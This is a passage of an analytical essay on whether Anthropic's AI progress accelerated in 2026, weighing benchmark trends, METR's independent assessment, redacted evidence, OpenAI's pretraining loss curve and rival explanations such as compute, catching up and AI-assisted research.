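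### The next model returned to the line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 soon afterwards. It scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, which put it less than a month ahead and well within the usual scatter. This is what we would expect if Mythos Preview were an outlier.

But Opus 4.7 succeeded Opus 4.6 and was less capable than Mythos Preview. Leaked material described Mythos Preview as the first of a new class of models, called Capybara, larger than the Opus class. If that is right, Opus 4.7 shows only that the smaller class was still improving at the old rate. Even this is uncertain, because Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs, and the Opus models might have improved more slowly without them.

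Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio because it did not set a record. Even if it had scored three points below the line, Anthropic's calculation would have produced the same range of 1.86 to 4.3.

### Explanations offered that spring

A larger training run was the simplest explanation. If compute grows fivefold a year and accounts for about half of ordinary progress, as in the earlier illustration, a five-month lead requires about four times the expected compute. One outside guess, based on Anthropic's total computing supply, put Mythos Preview at around 10²⁷ FLOP, though such guesses can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. That figure is roughly what the fivefold trend predicts for the industry's largest runs, but it could be well above Anthropic's earlier compute trend. If compute was the cause, the lead should fade once later models' training compute returns to that trend.

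Benchmark selection could also have exaggerated the lead. Anthropic used the tests that its staff follow regularly, and a company is likely to improve most on the tests it watches. Outside estimates support this explanation. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that they put Mythos Preview on the trend of Epoch's public index.

One task in the system card shows how much test conditions matter. A model has to make a piece of code run faster. With the standard harness, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up and Opus 4.6, the older model, a 190-fold one. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 had reached 427-fold.

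However, a model on the industry's trend may still be a real improvement, because a company that has fallen behind its rivals can rise above its own trend just by catching up with them.

Anthropic, however, interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from research by humans, without significant help from AI models. It gave outside reviewers more detail about that research but would not describe it publicly, so readers could not check Anthropic's most direct evidence.

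Anthropic cared about the role of AI because its safety policy has a threshold for AI compressing two years of progress into one. It gave further reasons to think that AI had not doubled the rate of progress. Any AI help reflected in the slope leading up to Mythos Preview could only have come from earlier models, so the slope was no evidence of what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. Anthropic also followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution and found they were exaggerated.

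Anthropic's remaining argument started from its technical staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs compute for experiments. Doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is ln 2/ln 40, or 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or 1.3. Anthropic's reasoning therefore implied a noticeable speed-up from AI, but one much smaller than the slope ratio.

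The fourfold figure is the weak point. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people have in judging such things. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research. The Mythos Preview system card included a similar survey, which asked only 18 people whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

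None of these explanations was clearly right in the spring of 2026. Greater model size fitted the known facts best, because it would explain both Mythos Preview's lead and Opus 4.7's return to the trend. Human research could also have contributed, since making an unusually large training run work is a research problem.

### The public index stayed straight

Anthropic's trend sped up in the spring, but the trend across all companies' models did not. Of the thirteen record-setting reasoning models on Epoch's index up to June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and only the last, Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic. For most of that period, Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast without affecting the overall trend, because none of them set a record.

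The trend continued into the autumn. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of the trend line. By mid-November the line had reached about 168. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both released that month, would each need that score to be exactly on trend and about 174 to be above Epoch's 90% band. Their scores on the index are not yet established.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November evaluation of public models, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

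### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used evidence that outsiders could not get from released models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

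METR measured how fast AECI scores had risen since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate. The result depended on which models and methods it used:

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
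| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It added that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The unreleased models matter more than the small rise from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October 2026. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with only the released models, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate, which would be a level shift. But the unreleased models moved further and further above the old trend line, as they would after a change of slope.

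Unreleased models can also distort a trend over time. Analysts usually date older models by their release, but they can only date an unreleased model by its training or internal use. If release normally came two months after training, mixing the two kinds of date would make a year's progress seem to have taken ten months, and a slope ratio of 1.7 would become 2.0. Every model needs the same kind of date for the comparison to be sound.

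Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case some of the later rise is only a correction. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and a rough calculation supports this. Under the same assumptions as before, training compute would have to grow about 90-fold a year to raise the total rate to 1.9 times its old value on its own. No company could hide or sustain that for long. METR also had figures for training compute in each domain, so it could notice more easily than outsiders if compute for reinforcement learning was growing rapidly while the total grew slowly.

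### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development, and guessed that the share was about 80%. If the rate doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate.

That guess is much less certain than the measurement. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. METR thought causes other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. It also found that AI systems had not yet done major model-training tasks on their own, so most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers.

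In informal polls on Slack, staff put their productivity gain as high as 12-fold in October. METR gave these answers little weight. Even if they were accurate, a 12-fold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.6, assuming progress scales with productivity to the power of 0.19, as derived from Anthropic's April statement. This is close to METR's estimate, but both the polls and the formula are too rough for the agreement to be strong evidence.

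METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the measurement. The AECI consists mainly of tasks with easily verified results, so it may not reflect progress on vaguer work. Developers may have fitted their models too closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team did not fully agree.

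Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore see the benchmark trend, which is fairly strong evidence of acceleration, but has to take the attribution of that acceleration to AI largely on trust.

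METR's parallel review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what readers lose to such redactions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

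### Speeding up or catching up

A rival explanation does not involve any contribution from AI. After METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the industry-wide acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break at that time but had a similar one in late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. That break is visible on the public index without any internal data.

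On this account, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic began later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to help from AI, because the models of 2024 were not good enough to help much.

The public scores fit this well. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's best model of May 2024 a score of 128.8 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the following month, 130.0. About two years later, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Each company had gained about 33 points, although at different times. If AI assistance had given Anthropic a large advantage of its own, Anthropic should have gained more than OpenAI over the whole period. By June 2026 it had not, at least with its released models.

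Catching up would also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer. The other companies' earlier rate already included OpenAI's acceleration, so there was less room for further acceleration.

nostalgebraist's argument does not rule out a contribution from AI in 2026. METR thought other causes were important in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. On the public evidence, the most likely explanation seems to be that reinforcement learning started Anthropic's acceleration and AI assistance sustained it. However, METR's 80% looks high if reinforcement learning had already doubled OpenAI's rate without AI's help.

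Later models should make the cause clearer. If Anthropic has only caught up, its rate should stay steady and close to its rivals'. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's rate should keep rising as its models improve, and other companies with equally good models should speed up a second time. The trend line for all companies should then bend upwards, which it had not done by September.

### A break in OpenAI's loss

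In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The post links a model with a loss of about 0.76 to the company's sudden run of results in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to these losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 is on the steep part. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* compares GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, which had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart, and GPT-5.2 with GPT-6.2, whose losses are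 far apart.

The loss and the public index therefore departed from their trends at different times. The index began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely falling, and kept the same pace in 2026 while the loss fell steeply. This fits the view that reinforcement learning and longer thinking produced most of the gains of 2024 and 2025. Better pre-training may have become the main source of progress in 2026, just as those gains began to slow. That would explain why the slowdown some forecasters expected has not appeared, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

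OpenAI's change of tokenizer can't explain the bend in 2026, because it came with GPT-4o in 2024. The unknown loss floor can't explain it either, because a model approaching the floor should improve more slowly. Some readers suspected an artefact because the tokenizer change could distort comparisons with older models and because the sample of held-out text is small.

OpenAI attributed the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to its most recent designs. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a possible history as "the null hypothesis to beat". In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had unused compute to enlarge its models.

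If this history is right, the fast decline should end when OpenAI has used up the backlog, leaving a level shift. The data cover less than a year since the bend, too short a period to distinguish a level shift from a lasting change of slope. The case is also a warning about Anthropic. One leading company's progress changed pace abruptly in 2026, and the company attributed only a minor part of the change to AI.

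### What is missing on architecture

In December Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it can help separate the causes of Anthropic's rise. Better pre-training probably contributed if the loss began to fall faster at about the same time as the AECI's rise sped up. If the loss stayed on its old trend, the improvement must have come from later training, longer thinking or the tests.

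A faster fall in loss would still not identify a new architecture, because larger runs, better data and better optimizers lower the loss too.

A new architecture could have produced Mythos Preview's lead. Five months of progress corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 4, less than the sevenfold gain measured for mixture-of-experts models. But a training run with four times the compute would have produced the same lead. Opus 4.7 is slight evidence against a new architecture. If Anthropic had found a design that made every model four times as efficient, it would have had good reason to use it in the next Opus model, which should then also have been well above the trend line. The evidence is only slight because Opus 4.7 may have shared its underlying network with an older model.

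A single new architecture does not explain the year's faster trend well. A better offset raises performance only once, and no measured change in the exponent is nearly large enough to double the rate of progress. A lasting doubling would require a steady supply of improvements. AI assistance could explain why there were more improvements, but not whether they were to architecture, data, reinforcement learning or the use of hardware.

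Anthropic has much of the information that would settle this. METR saw internal measurements of data efficiency, compute utilisation, and algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.
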